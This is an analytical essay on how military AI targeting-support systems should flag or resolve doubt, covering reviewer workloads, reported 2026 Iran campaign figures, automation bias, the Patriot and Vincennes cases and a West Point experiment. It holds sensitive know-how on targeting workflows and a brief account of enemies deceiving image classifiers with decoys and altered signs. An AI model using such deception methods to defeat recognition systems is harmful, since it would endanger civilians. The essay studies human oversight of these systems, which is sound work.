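An advisory notice takes almost no effort for the officer to handle, so developers can use it for minor doubts. It is a weak safeguard for serious ones because the records don't show whether the officer considered it or ignored it. If the officer must answer, the records at least include a name and a reason that others can examine later. The answer may still be worthless, because an officer who has typed "checked, proceed" 40 times that day can type it again without checking anything.

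A block works best when a specific action can remove the doubt. For example, if a case is blocked because there is "no image less than 90 days old", a new image lifts the block. A block for "confidence 70 per cent" works badly because no particular check would lift it, and users would soon look for a way around it. Blocks also need an override for emergencies, such as a patrol under fire, but if officers use it every day, the block is working only as a notice that needs an answer.

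Automatic referral to a senior approver makes sense when that person has wider knowledge or the authority to accept the risk. The old casualty cut-offs triggered referrals of this kind. But if an analyst doubts whether a roof belongs to a market, the case should go to another analyst, however junior, who has seen the building from the street.

Someone also has to decide what happens when no one answers a flag, and using one setting for every target would be a mistake. For a building that the law presumes to be civilian in case of doubt, an unanswered flag should mean no attack. The warehouse is a fixed site, so waiting until tomorrow will usually do little harm, though the fuel could be moved. If a gunman is firing at troops, the people on the spot should decide.

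### Systems that ask questions

A system can also question the user's decision. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second program that runs alongside a medical decision-support system and asks the doctor about the decision. It looks for the weakest evidence for that decision, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and missing evidence that could have changed the recommendation.

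Haselager and colleagues give the example of a 40-year-old man who had suffered from back pain for over a year. The existing software estimated a 28 per cent chance that surgery would help, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment. The pain persisted. A physiotherapist on the programme then wondered whether his spinal canal had narrowed, which fitted several symptoms, such as leg pain that came on when he walked and went away when he rested. A scan confirmed it, and three months after an operation he had no symptoms. Haselager and colleagues want a machine that would have prompted the surgeon with the physiotherapist's question at the first consultation.

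For the warehouse, such a program might generate these questions: What evidence of fuel storage is less than eight years old? Why would a fuel store have a row of parked cars outside? Has anyone watched the entrance? These questions are more useful than a percentage because each suggests something to look up. The program could also generate them for targets with high scores, which ordinary flags don't cover.

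If every record repeats the same mistake, though, the program will find no strong evidence for the alternative, and only the question about missing evidence will help. Questions also take time, and Fischer, who worked on the same proposal, leaves open how often a machine can ask them before they become a nuisance. The back-pain version was hypothetical when Haselager and colleagues described it, and Fischer presents the benefit as a hypothesis. Any benefit to a surgeon with a clinic appointment may also not carry over to a commander with ten minutes to decide.

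### How many reviewers a force would need

Any flag that sends a case to a person needs a person with time to look at it. Suppose that a system proposes 1,000 targets an hour and flags 20 per cent of them, and that each flagged case takes ten minutes:

1,000 × 0.20 × 10 = 2,000 minutes of review per hour

2,000 / 60 = 33.3 reviewers

The force would need 34 reviewers on duty at all times, or just over 100 people in eight-hour shifts. There would still be hardly any slack, since 34 reviewers can clear 204 cases an hour and 200 arrive. If the share of flagged cases rose to 30 per cent for one hour, 96 cases would be left over, and clearing them would take a day.

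A queue also changes the deferral rule, because each extra case delays all those behind it, and so a review adds more total delay when reviewers are busy. A system that accounted for this would narrow the band of uncertain cases and refer a smaller share to reviewers during the heaviest bombing. The alternative, which the formula does not include, is to propose targets more slowly.

The figure of 1,000 an hour comes from US Army leaders. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that they hoped units could use the Maven Smart System to make that many "high-quality decisions", "choosing and dismissing targets". In exercises, a targeting cell of about 20 people had matched the performance of one of more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. The director of the NGA repeated the 1,000-decision goal in almost the same words in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’*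 (2025).

Later accounts describe the decisions as targets. Army Times ran the headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, and Woodcock and Dorsey write of an ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. The original goal includes decisions not to strike, so it implies fewer attacks than these accounts suggest. Still, 20 people making 1,000 decisions an hour would have only 72 seconds of working time for each. If they spent ten minutes on each flagged case, they could review only 120 of the 200 in an hour and would have no time for the other 800 cases.

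The campaign against Iran was much slower than that. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a figure of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours at a briefing on 2 March 2026, published as Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Rudaw reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, then gave a figure of nearly 2,000 in under 100 hours. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April.

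Woodcock and Dorsey cite a far higher early rate of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by xAI's language model Grok. The 5,000 is probably a count of munitions, since the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026) gives that number of munitions for the same period. Central Command reported 5,000 targets only for the first ten days, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* (2026).

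The claim about Grok seems to go back to a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes Stanley crediting Maven with enabling US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Air Force Times reports that he called this a testament to the efficiency Grok made possible. Stanley doesn't credit Grok with generating the targets in either passage. The government filed the statement to defend a power plant that supplies xAI's data centre, so it had a reason to stress how useful Grok was.

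According to GZERO Media (2026), Katrina Manson puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS attributes the claim of a fivefold increase in speed to an anonymous NGA official quoted in Manson's book, so the higher number may be based on one person's estimate.

The table applies the same assumptions, 20 per cent flagged and ten minutes each, to these rates.

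| Reported figure | Targets or decisions per hour | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours | 42 | 2 |
| 2,000 targets struck in 100 hours | 20 | 1 |
| 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | 14 | 1 |
| Capacity of 5,000 targets a day | 208 | 7 |
| Army goal of 1,000 decisions an hour | 1,000 | 34 |

Even on the first day, two reviewers on duty at a time could have handled the flagged cases, and seven could have spent ten minutes on every target struck. The real workload was larger, because staff must also have considered targets they did not strike, and the number of those targets is not public. Ten minutes is enough to check a date and look at a recent image, but not to have the intelligence agencies vet a case.

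The first-day rate is a poor measure of how fast anyone was checking targets. Caine described the strikes as the result of months and sometimes years of planning, and US forces were working through a long-standing list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. In an interview published as Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says the 1,000 strikes need not have been due to AI. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS thinks the force was probably adding targets more slowly by then, since identifying and validating new ones takes time.

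The need for speed is therefore a weak excuse for failing to check a fixed site that had been on the list for years, since seven people could have spent an hour on each of the 13,000 targets in about a year. It better explains mistakes about targets found during the campaign, when staff have hours or less. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems largely worked as programmed but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Newer tools could widen this gap, because faster proposals don't shorten a ten-minute review. One such tool is meant to offer commanders new target options "within seconds" (Tucker, 2026, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

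### Cases without a flag

Flagging some cases changes how people treat the rest. A target may go unflagged only because its score was above a threshold, or because the system had no check for the relevant problem. But an officer who sees a warning on every fifth target may conclude that the software has checked the other four and found them safe. The designs described by Sargeant and colleagues could encourage this mistake, because the user sees no confidence score for unflagged cases and cannot tell a score of 96 per cent from one of 99.9 per cent.

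An invented example shows how much the share of mistakes flagged could matter. Suppose a list contains 90 mistaken targets. Without flags, officers check every target with moderate care and catch half of the mistakes, which is 45. With flags, they catch nine in ten of the flagged mistakes and none of the others. If the system flags 70 of the 90, they catch 63. If it flags 50, they catch 45, the same as without flags. If it flags only 30, they catch 27, which is worse than having no flags. Under these assumptions, the system helps only if it flags more than 50 of the 90 mistakes, or about 56 per cent.

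Flags are likely to miss the most mistakes where the model is weakest. Sargeant and colleagues cite research in which setting aside uncertain cases made a model even less accurate on the remaining cases from groups it already handled badly. In a targeting system, the model might be less accurate on unflagged images from an unfamiliar region than on all images from that region, even though the unflagged ones look safe.

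Officers review every target before a strike and are supposed to catch these cases. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that human approval could become "a mere formality". If it does, little else would stop a mistake that the system did not flag.

Developers can reduce the problem by showing what the system has checked for every target, flagged or not. The entry for the warehouse might read "no-strike list: searched; last observation: eight years ago; current use: not checked". A force can also send reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases, without telling them which cases were unflagged. At 1,000 proposals an hour, a 5 per cent sample of the 800 unflagged cases would add 40 reviews and require about seven more reviewers. At the rate of the first day in Iran, the same sampling rate would have added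 fewer than two reviews an hour. The force could use the results to estimate how many mistakes its threshold lets through and adjust the threshold.

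## Whether a system should flag doubt or resolve it

A deferral rule is only worth having if people ought to see the doubtful cases in the first place. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. The legal duties fall on the people who plan and decide attacks.
2. A system that resolves doubt hides from those people a fact they need.
3. Systems can detect enough of the doubtful cases.
4. People with time and information judge those cases better than the system does.

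The claims about duties and hidden facts depend mostly on the law, so they apply to any software. The claims about detection and judgement depend on how well particular systems and people perform, so they could be true of one headquarters but not another.

### Legal duties and staff summaries

The treaty places its duties on people. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI states that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, and that AI should support those decisions without impairing or replacing them. Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that distinction is a rule for combatants, so critics misunderstand it if they think autonomous weapons violate it simply by being bad at telling civilians from combatants. By the same reasoning, unreliable decision-support software does not itself break the law, but a commander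 may break it by relying on the software in the wrong way.

One argument for letting systems resolve doubt is that commanders have never seen the raw evidence. Before a target reaches the commander, an analyst compares the reports, sets aside those that look wrong and labels the target, for example as a "fuel store". Nobody thinks the commander breaks the law by reading that label instead of 400 pages of intercepts. If an analyst may settle a doubt on the commander's behalf, it is not obvious why software may not do the same.

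A commander can ask an analyst what a summary left out, and an analyst who has settled a serious doubt usually remembers it. The software applied a threshold that somebody chose months earlier without this warehouse in mind. But software can also record what it left out, possibly more reliably than a tired analyst remembers it. Summaries by people have also failed badly, as in Mosul, where the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were in the building. Analysts and software should therefore meet the same standard. Their summaries may leave out details, but not a doubt that could change the decision, such as a 30 per cent chance that the warehouse is a market.

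### Hidden doubts and buried ones

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. In automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, so the commander can only approve or refuse the one target on the screen. Training people to be sceptical helps with automation bias but does little about options they never see. Talbert therefore wants military doctrine to define when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or explicit uncertainty, even if this slows the work.

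Too many flags may bury the important ones. Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* (2019) describes a pipeline that spilled nearly a million gallons of crude oil in Michigan in 2010 after its operators repeatedly ignored critical alarms, because earlier false alarms had desensitised them. Even correct flags take attention. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) treats judgement as a finite resource that runs down with fatigue, overload and emotional stress. If staff can properly examine 30 flags a day and 300 arrive unsorted, a flag about a school has a one-in-ten chance of being properly examined. Software that silently settled the 270 least important doubts would do better than software that flagged everything.

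A flag can also narrow what people think about. A doctor writing in The Hospitalist noticed that alerts had changed the first question in a consultation from what might be happening with the patient to why the alert had appeared. Similarly, an analyst who gets the flag "no image less than 90 days old" might order an image and clear the flag without ever asking who owns the cars outside.

Systems have to resolve some doubts, and the disagreement is about which ones. A reasonable test is to flag a doubt if any plausible answer would change what the commander does. If the software can't tell whether a warehouse roof is steel or concrete, and the same bomb would work on both, it can choose one without asking. Under this test, it would always flag doubt about whether the building is a fuel store or a market. The doubts that the system resolves can stay in the record for anyone who opens it.

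Somebody has to build this test into the software. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that ethical and legal limits work better when they are built into the interface, the escalation thresholds and the command workflow than when outside reviewers apply them periodically. That is probably right for everyday cases, since outside reviewers won't be available at all hours. But a force still needs outside review to find out whether it has chosen the wrong test.

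### Errors that raise no flag

The worst errors may be the ones the system does not detect. In a training exercise that Talbert describes, one team used AI to monitor hotel surveillance feeds for a role-player from the other team. The role-player left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system had not malfunctioned, but it moved that feed down its ranking in favour of better matches. When another sensor later suggested that the person had left the building, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised the role-player's uneven gait. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how a system can settle a question wrongly without detecting any uncertainty.

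Models of civilian harm have similar gaps. The legal researcher Geairon (2026) notes in *Deciding under algorithms* that people in war zones improvise repairs and bring in aid along informal routes that databases often omit. A commander who relies on such a model may overlook serious harm that nobody decided to ignore. But Geairon also gives an example in which software reveals harm, a possible strike on an electrical substation that serves both the enemy's forces and a city. Without a model, planners know only that the strike could cut power to homes, hospitals and water pumps for an unknown time. A simulation can estimate how long the outage would last and which areas it would affect. These estimates may raise a doubt that a busy planner would not have had.

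Some errors go unflagged, which is a reason not to rely on flags alone. It is not a reason to let systems resolve doubt, because a system that fails to detect a doubt can resolve it correctly only by luck. No public figures seem to show what share of serious targeting errors any system in use would flag, so nobody outside the armed forces can say whether systems detect enough of them.

### Judgement under stress

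People do not always judge doubtful cases well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) argues that rejecting good advice from a machine can be as harmful as trusting bad advice. It cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's correct identification of it as civilian.

Wood and Rebera imagine a commander watching an adversary mobilise large numbers of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. She can cope for now, but expects that a second front or sabotage behind her lines would overwhelm her. If she carried on as before, small lapses might go unnoticed and together lead to deaths. Wood and Rebera conclude that she should consider handing some work to opaque AI systems, but only if simpler systems and colleagues can't take it on. The work could be fairly narrow, such as sorting surveillance data or launching interceptors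 at incoming missiles.

The premise about human judgement applies only to people with time and information, so the Vincennes case does not refute it. With that limit, the premise would matter little if those conditions were rare in war, but they often hold for fixed sites such as the warehouse. They may not hold at all for a gun crew that appeared four minutes ago, and the case for flagging is much weaker there.

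Wood and Rebera's solution also depends on the commander noticing that her own capacity for judgement is running low, which exhaustion may make harder to notice. They partly accept this, since they would keep such systems away from people who lack the honesty and self-knowledge to use them. It might be more reliable to count each reviewer's flagged cases and hours worked, and to slow the system's proposals when either passes a limit.

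### Friction and speed

Many officials and commentators want to avoid slowing down. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in a March 2026 video, reported by DefenseScoop, that AI tools can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. He added that humans will always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot". According to Klare, US officials value how quickly Maven selects and reselects targets because it lets US forces keep striking before Iran can rebuild what it has lost. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the whole cycle runs at human speed as long as a human sits at the "decide" step, and that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than America is.

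Woodcock and Dorsey, who defend friction because it leaves room for verification and doubt, also fear that speed could change how people apply the law. The legal standard for commanders is what was feasible and reasonable. If everyone gets used to working at machine speed, a ten-minute check may no longer seem feasible, and people may accept more civilian deaths as reasonable mistakes. An article in the US Army War College's War Room gives a military reason for caution. American doctrine has long described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which feedback corrects mistakes, and the article warns that the rush to act faster is replacing this loop with a one-way path from prediction to action.

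Cooper's promise and the argument in The Cipher Brief are hard to combine. If people make every final decision, software can save time only on the steps before it. But those savings may be larger than the delay that friction adds. If analysing one target used to take eight hours and now takes one minute, adding a ten-minute check brings the total to 11 minutes and still keeps 98 per cent of the time saved. This calculation is for a single target, and a long queue of flagged cases would change it.

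Talbert takes a position between the two camps. Speed should take priority over friction in missile defence and against drone swarms, where survival depends on seconds, but Talbert would keep friction in deliberate strikes. Talbert proposes that the person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the attack, that analysts should record a first judgement before they see the confidence score, and that the approver should explain in one sentence why the target qualifies now. Talbert also argues that challenging a target should be as easy as accepting it, because approval becomes the default if it takes one click and a challenge takes five.

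Talbert concedes that these measures take staff and time, and that people under pressure will find ways around them or comply without thinking. The one-sentence reason probably requires the least staff and time. For the warehouse, an honest approver would have to write something like "an eight-year-old database entry lists it as a fuel store", and having to write that might be enough to stop the strike.

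### If the software is more accurate

The most serious argument against flagging applies if tests show that the software distinguishes military from civilian buildings more accurately than analysts do. When an analyst and the software disagreed, the software would then be more likely to be right, and some of the analyst's mistaken overrides would kill civilians. It would be little comfort to their families that a human had made the decision. Across the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy would amount to 130 targets.

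The public figures for Maven, which are old, show analysts outperforming the software. But AI systems are improving quickly, so the case for flagging doubt should not depend on the software remaining worse than people.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites Fritz's *Deference to opaque systems and morally exemplary decisions* (2024) as a general defence of the view that people should defer to decision-support systems under certain conditions. Any such view seems to require that the software be better at the kind of case in question, not only on average. Suppose software labels 1,000 buildings and gets 960 right, while analysts working alone get 900 right. The software is right on 882 of the 900 clear cases and 78 of the 100 doubtful ones. The analysts are right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds, so they do better than the software on the doubtful cases.

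Software alone: 882 + 78 = 960 correct

Software, with analysts judging the doubtful cases: 882 + 90 = 972 correct

Software, with exhausted analysts who get 70 of the doubtful cases right: 882 + 70 = 952 correct

The rested analysts improve the result even though they are less accurate than the software overall, because they are more accurate on the cases they receive. The exhausted analysts make the result worse. The software's higher average accuracy is therefore not enough to decide whether to defer to it on doubtful cases.

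Accuracy figures also come from past cases. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) warns that these systems forecast from past behaviour, which may be a poor guide to the circumstances of a particular attack. Advertised success rates can also be misleading, because some systems keep learning from new data and their performance changes. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics of such weapons treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to read. People who claim that a machine is superior can make the same mistake.

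The tests measure facts, not legal judgement. A system can be scored on photographs, but not on which expected harms would have been excessive, because no answer key exists for that question. Even a correct identification may leave out something important. Wood and Rebera mention cases in which soldiers hesitate to shoot an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The system may correctly identify him as a lawful target, but it may not detect what made the soldiers hesitate.

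In reply to the accuracy argument, Woodcock and Dorsey say that people and AI systems produce outcomes together, so comparing one against the other is misleading. This is true, but a force can still test the combination and compare it with the software alone. The combination may become worse at catching errors as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

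Some objections to deference do not depend on accuracy. *What we owe to decision-subjects* argues that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to fail in this duty. Its examples are loans and parole. In targeting, the duty seems to matter less than the number of deaths, since the people next to the warehouse presumably care most about not being bombed. It might still matter where the software and the analysts are about equally accurate.

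The accuracy argument is about whose answer to follow, and a commander can follow the software's answer while still knowing that it came with a 30 per cent doubt. Hiding the doubt would save lives only if seeing it led people to make worse decisions. That could happen, but the consequences depend on which way people err. Wrongly overriding the software to cancel a strike may let a real threat survive, but it doesn't itself kill civilians, as attacking something the software had correctly identified as civilian does.

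### Dropping targets but never clearing them

This difference suggests a compromise, one-way resolution, in which the system may drop a doubtful target without asking anyone but may never clear one for attack. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose something similar for weapons. A missile's sensors would look for protected locations, signs of surrender and protected symbols such as the red cross. The missile would never select a target itself, but it would abort a strike that humans had ordered if it unexpectedly detected one of these near the target.

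Galliott and Scholz contrast this with roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a prototype that assesses whether proposed lethal actions comply with the laws of war, including proportionality, and the rules of engagement. They argue that a short list of fixed prohibitions is less likely to introduce fatal errors than a program that must reason about everything that is ethically permissible.

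One-way resolution, in which the software can drop doubtful targets but can't clear any for attack, fits the doubt rule fairly well. Dropping a target is not an attack, the law of targeting does not oblige a force to strike every lawful target, and people must still verify each target they strike. But the doubt rule requires attackers to treat a building as civilian only while the doubt lasts, and it doesn't require them to stop investigating. Dropping a target can also endanger civilians elsewhere. If the system drops a doubtful fuel store in open country, the commander may strike a confirmed one beside a block of flats. The treaty requires attackers who can choose between objectives of similar military value to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least, but a commander can't do so if the system has already dropped that option.

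Making sure that the system never clears a target is also harder than it sounds. If it drops every building with less than a 50 per cent chance of being military and lists the rest without comment, officers may treat a listing as approval, just as they may treat a missing flag as a sign of safety. The system should therefore still show what nobody has checked about each remaining target.

Another objection is that one-way resolution hides threats to a force's own troops. Suppose the system drops 200 sites, each with a 10 per cent chance of concealing a missile launcher. Dropping any one of them is easy to defend, but together they probably conceal about 20 launchers, and an officer planning a convoy needs to know that. The system should therefore remove the sites from the target list but keep them on the map of possible threats. The doubt rule restricts attacks, but it doesn't prevent a force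 from watching a building or sending the convoy another way. Officers should also be able to see which targets the system has dropped and restore one after verifying it. Otherwise humans would no longer decide what not to shoot, as Cooper promised they would.

Enemies might also learn to imitate civilians. Civilians' legal protection already gives them a reason to, whether or not anyone uses software. A fixed rule in a program makes the deception more reliable, since an enemy can park a school bus outside a depot, see whether a strike follows and repeat whatever works. Talbert cites reports of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons, and the side that was fooled lost about half its forces. Those decoys were meant to attract fire rather than prevent it, but they exploited the same kind of predictability.

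Galliott and Scholz give several replies to the objection that an enemy could misuse protected symbols. Using a fake red cross to avoid attack is perfidy, which the treaty prohibits, and a force can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. Their weapon also reacts only to symbols that the planners did not expect, so a known fake would not stop it. They also consider paint that fools image recognition. One team altered stop signs so that a classifier always identified them as speed-limit signs, but another team found that systems which first locate the sign in the whole scene still recognised it every time. Galliott and Scholz accept that this needs more research, and road-sign tests differ greatly from battlefield conditions.

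These replies help less with ordinary civilian objects, because there is no register of genuine school buses in a war zone. A force could have analysts recheck a random sample of the dropped targets, which might reveal that many depots had recently acquired a bus. Correcting for this could go too far. Viveros Álvarez warns that if enemy fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance, a system might begin to treat all school buses and ambulances as legitimate targets. Under one-way resolution, the system should respond to the discovery by sending sites with buses to an analyst instead of dropping them, but it should never clear them for attack.

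## How people review machine recommendations

An analyst who checks a machine's recommendation can trust it too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion). Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a warehouse that the target list wrongly describes as a fuel store, even though a row of parked cars suggests otherwise. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an officer takes a missing flag as a sign of safety. Algorithm aversion leads people to reject output that deserves trust, such as a correct warning that the warehouse is now a market.

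*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2025), a law review article, lists several reasons why people reject algorithms: a desire for agency, a moral or emotional reaction against judgement by algorithms, and a belief that certain human experts have unique knowledge. Expertise may strengthen this aversion. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, quotes a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues in which professional forecasters relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and lost accuracy as a result. Collins adds that people tend to prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's, but their preference between an algorithm and a human adviser is less clear, so a senior officer who ignores the software may well ignore junior analysts too.

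### Two air-defence disasters

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, as FlightGlobal reported the following year. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Two of the 11 targets that US Patriot units fired on during the campaign were friendly aircraft.

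According to MIT Technology Review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army's operators "were trained to trust the system's software". The board thought heavy missile attacks would require such a design. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, was more critical. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, he wrote that a crew without enough training turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system".

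Automation bias was one of several causes. *Patriot Wars*, Hawley's report for the think tank CNAS, blames a complex mix of human and machine failures, and the Defense Science Board also criticised communications. According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, an Army research team recommended rethinking the automation to give operators effective control, and raising the crews' expertise. Either change alone would probably have achieved little, because experts can't use their knowledge if the system acts before they do, and novices with full control still have to rely on the label on the screen.

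The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they rejected correct data from the ship's Aegis combat system and killed all 290 people on an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues note that the crew were under extreme stress. The case is a less clear example of algorithm aversion than the Patriot shootings are of automation bias, because expecting an attack may have led the crew to disbelieve the data, and might have led them to disbelieve a human lookout too.

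Telling crews to trust their machines less might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped the airliner. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that two organisations can use the same technology very differently, and that choices about doctrine, training and certification can each introduce automation bias. That seems a better lesson from the two disasters than general advice about trust.

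### The West Point experiment

Accidents show that people make both mistakes, but not how often, because nobody investigates the cases that the crew got right. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tried to measure the rates with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They recruited the cadets from a compulsory international relations course and offered bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course total. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes that survey in full.

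Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task (high confidence) or still in testing and training (low confidence). They also randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description did not indicate whether a particular piece of advice was right.

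The cadets changed their answers less often than the public, but were more affected by whether the advice was described as high-confidence or low-confidence. Their switching rate was 0.085 after high-confidence advice and 0.046 after low-confidence advice. The public's two rates were nearly equal, at 0.117 and 0.114. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

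These rates do not match the summary tables in the same paper. The text gives overall switching rates of 0.065 for cadets and 0.116 for the public, while the tables give 0.14 and 0.23. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the most likely reason is that they divided the switches after each type of advice by the total number of rounds, instead of by the rounds with that type of advice. In that case, each group's two rates in the text should add up to its overall rate in the tables. The public's rates add up to about 0.23, which matches, and the cadets' add up to 0.131, a looser fit with 0.14. If this explanation is right, the cadets switched about 17 per cent of the time after high-confidence advice and 9 per cent after low-confidence advice, and the public about 23 per cent after both. It would still be true that only the cadets responded to the description.

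Switching is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. To measure errors, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could have checked the answer by eye.

| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the easier AI-advised rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
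| Counted as "algorithm aversion" | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second error rate is about twice the first because roughly half of the advice was wrong. It is more useful to a targeting staff because it estimates how often a wrong recommendation changes a reviewer's mind. By either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public.

The high figures for algorithm aversion are probably weak evidence of distrust. Kahn and colleagues count participants as averse if they did not switch to correct advice. They say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their results include about as many rounds as one would expect without that limit. The 44 per cent therefore seems to include cadets whose first answer was correct and who kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust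 of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The error rates also leave out a mistake that matters in targeting. When the AI agreed with a cadet's wrong first answer, the cadet kept it, but this did not count as automation bias. A reviewer who sees "fuel store" on the screen before looking at the image never forms a separate first answer, so the experiment may understate how often such a reviewer would accept an error. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could not revise an answer when no advice arrived.

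Training is a plausible explanation for the cadets' better results, but the experiment does not establish it. West Point teaches cadets about AI, and they scored nearly twice as high as the public on knowledge of it. But once Kahn and colleagues controlled for other differences, a participant's background in AI did not predict errors, while being a cadet did. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got 52 per cent right in the practice rounds, where guessing would give about 50, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The statistical model controls for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

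The cadets' 8.3 per cent error rate cannot be applied to a targeting staff, because the cadets were students who volunteered for a 12-minute survey about simple pictures, with no lives at stake. The two groups also answered three years apart, and chatbots became widely used in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, which is true of recognising an aircraft but less clearly true of deciding whether to believe an AI. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

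The larger survey gives a reason to be careful with short courses. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A one-day introduction might therefore move novices towards the most reliant group. This is only a possibility, because the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. A force could test it cheaply before training thousands of staff.

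### How the display of uncertainty changes reliance

The West Point experiment expressed uncertainty in words, whereas *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with traffic lights. In this non-military study, 104 people, about half of them students, answered customers' emails about Wi-Fi adapters. For each email, an AI ranked eight prepared replies, and participants saw either a decimal number or a coloured light beside each reply. They knew that the AI's first choice was right 80 per cent of the time. That choice was wrong for two of the ten emails, and the correct reply was then ranked second.

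Numbers worked better for one of those two emails, and lights for the other. In the first, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and the correct one 0.24, which were shown to the other group as yellow and red lights. Of the people who saw numbers, 96 per cent chose correctly, compared with 84 per cent of those who saw lights. In the second, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time 88 per cent of those who saw lights chose correctly, compared with 66 per cent of those who saw numbers. People seem to have avoided the right answer when its light was red, and to have taken two yellow lights as a sign that either reply could be right. But the emails also differed in difficulty, and two emails are very little evidence. No group worked without a display, so the study can't show whether either display was better than none.

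On that traffic-light scale, the warehouse's 70 per cent for "fuel store" would be yellow and its 21 per cent for "covered market" would be red. An analyst might take red to mean that the market can be ruled out, but a one-in-five chance of bombing a market is reason to keep checking. The colours, like a deferral rule, should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

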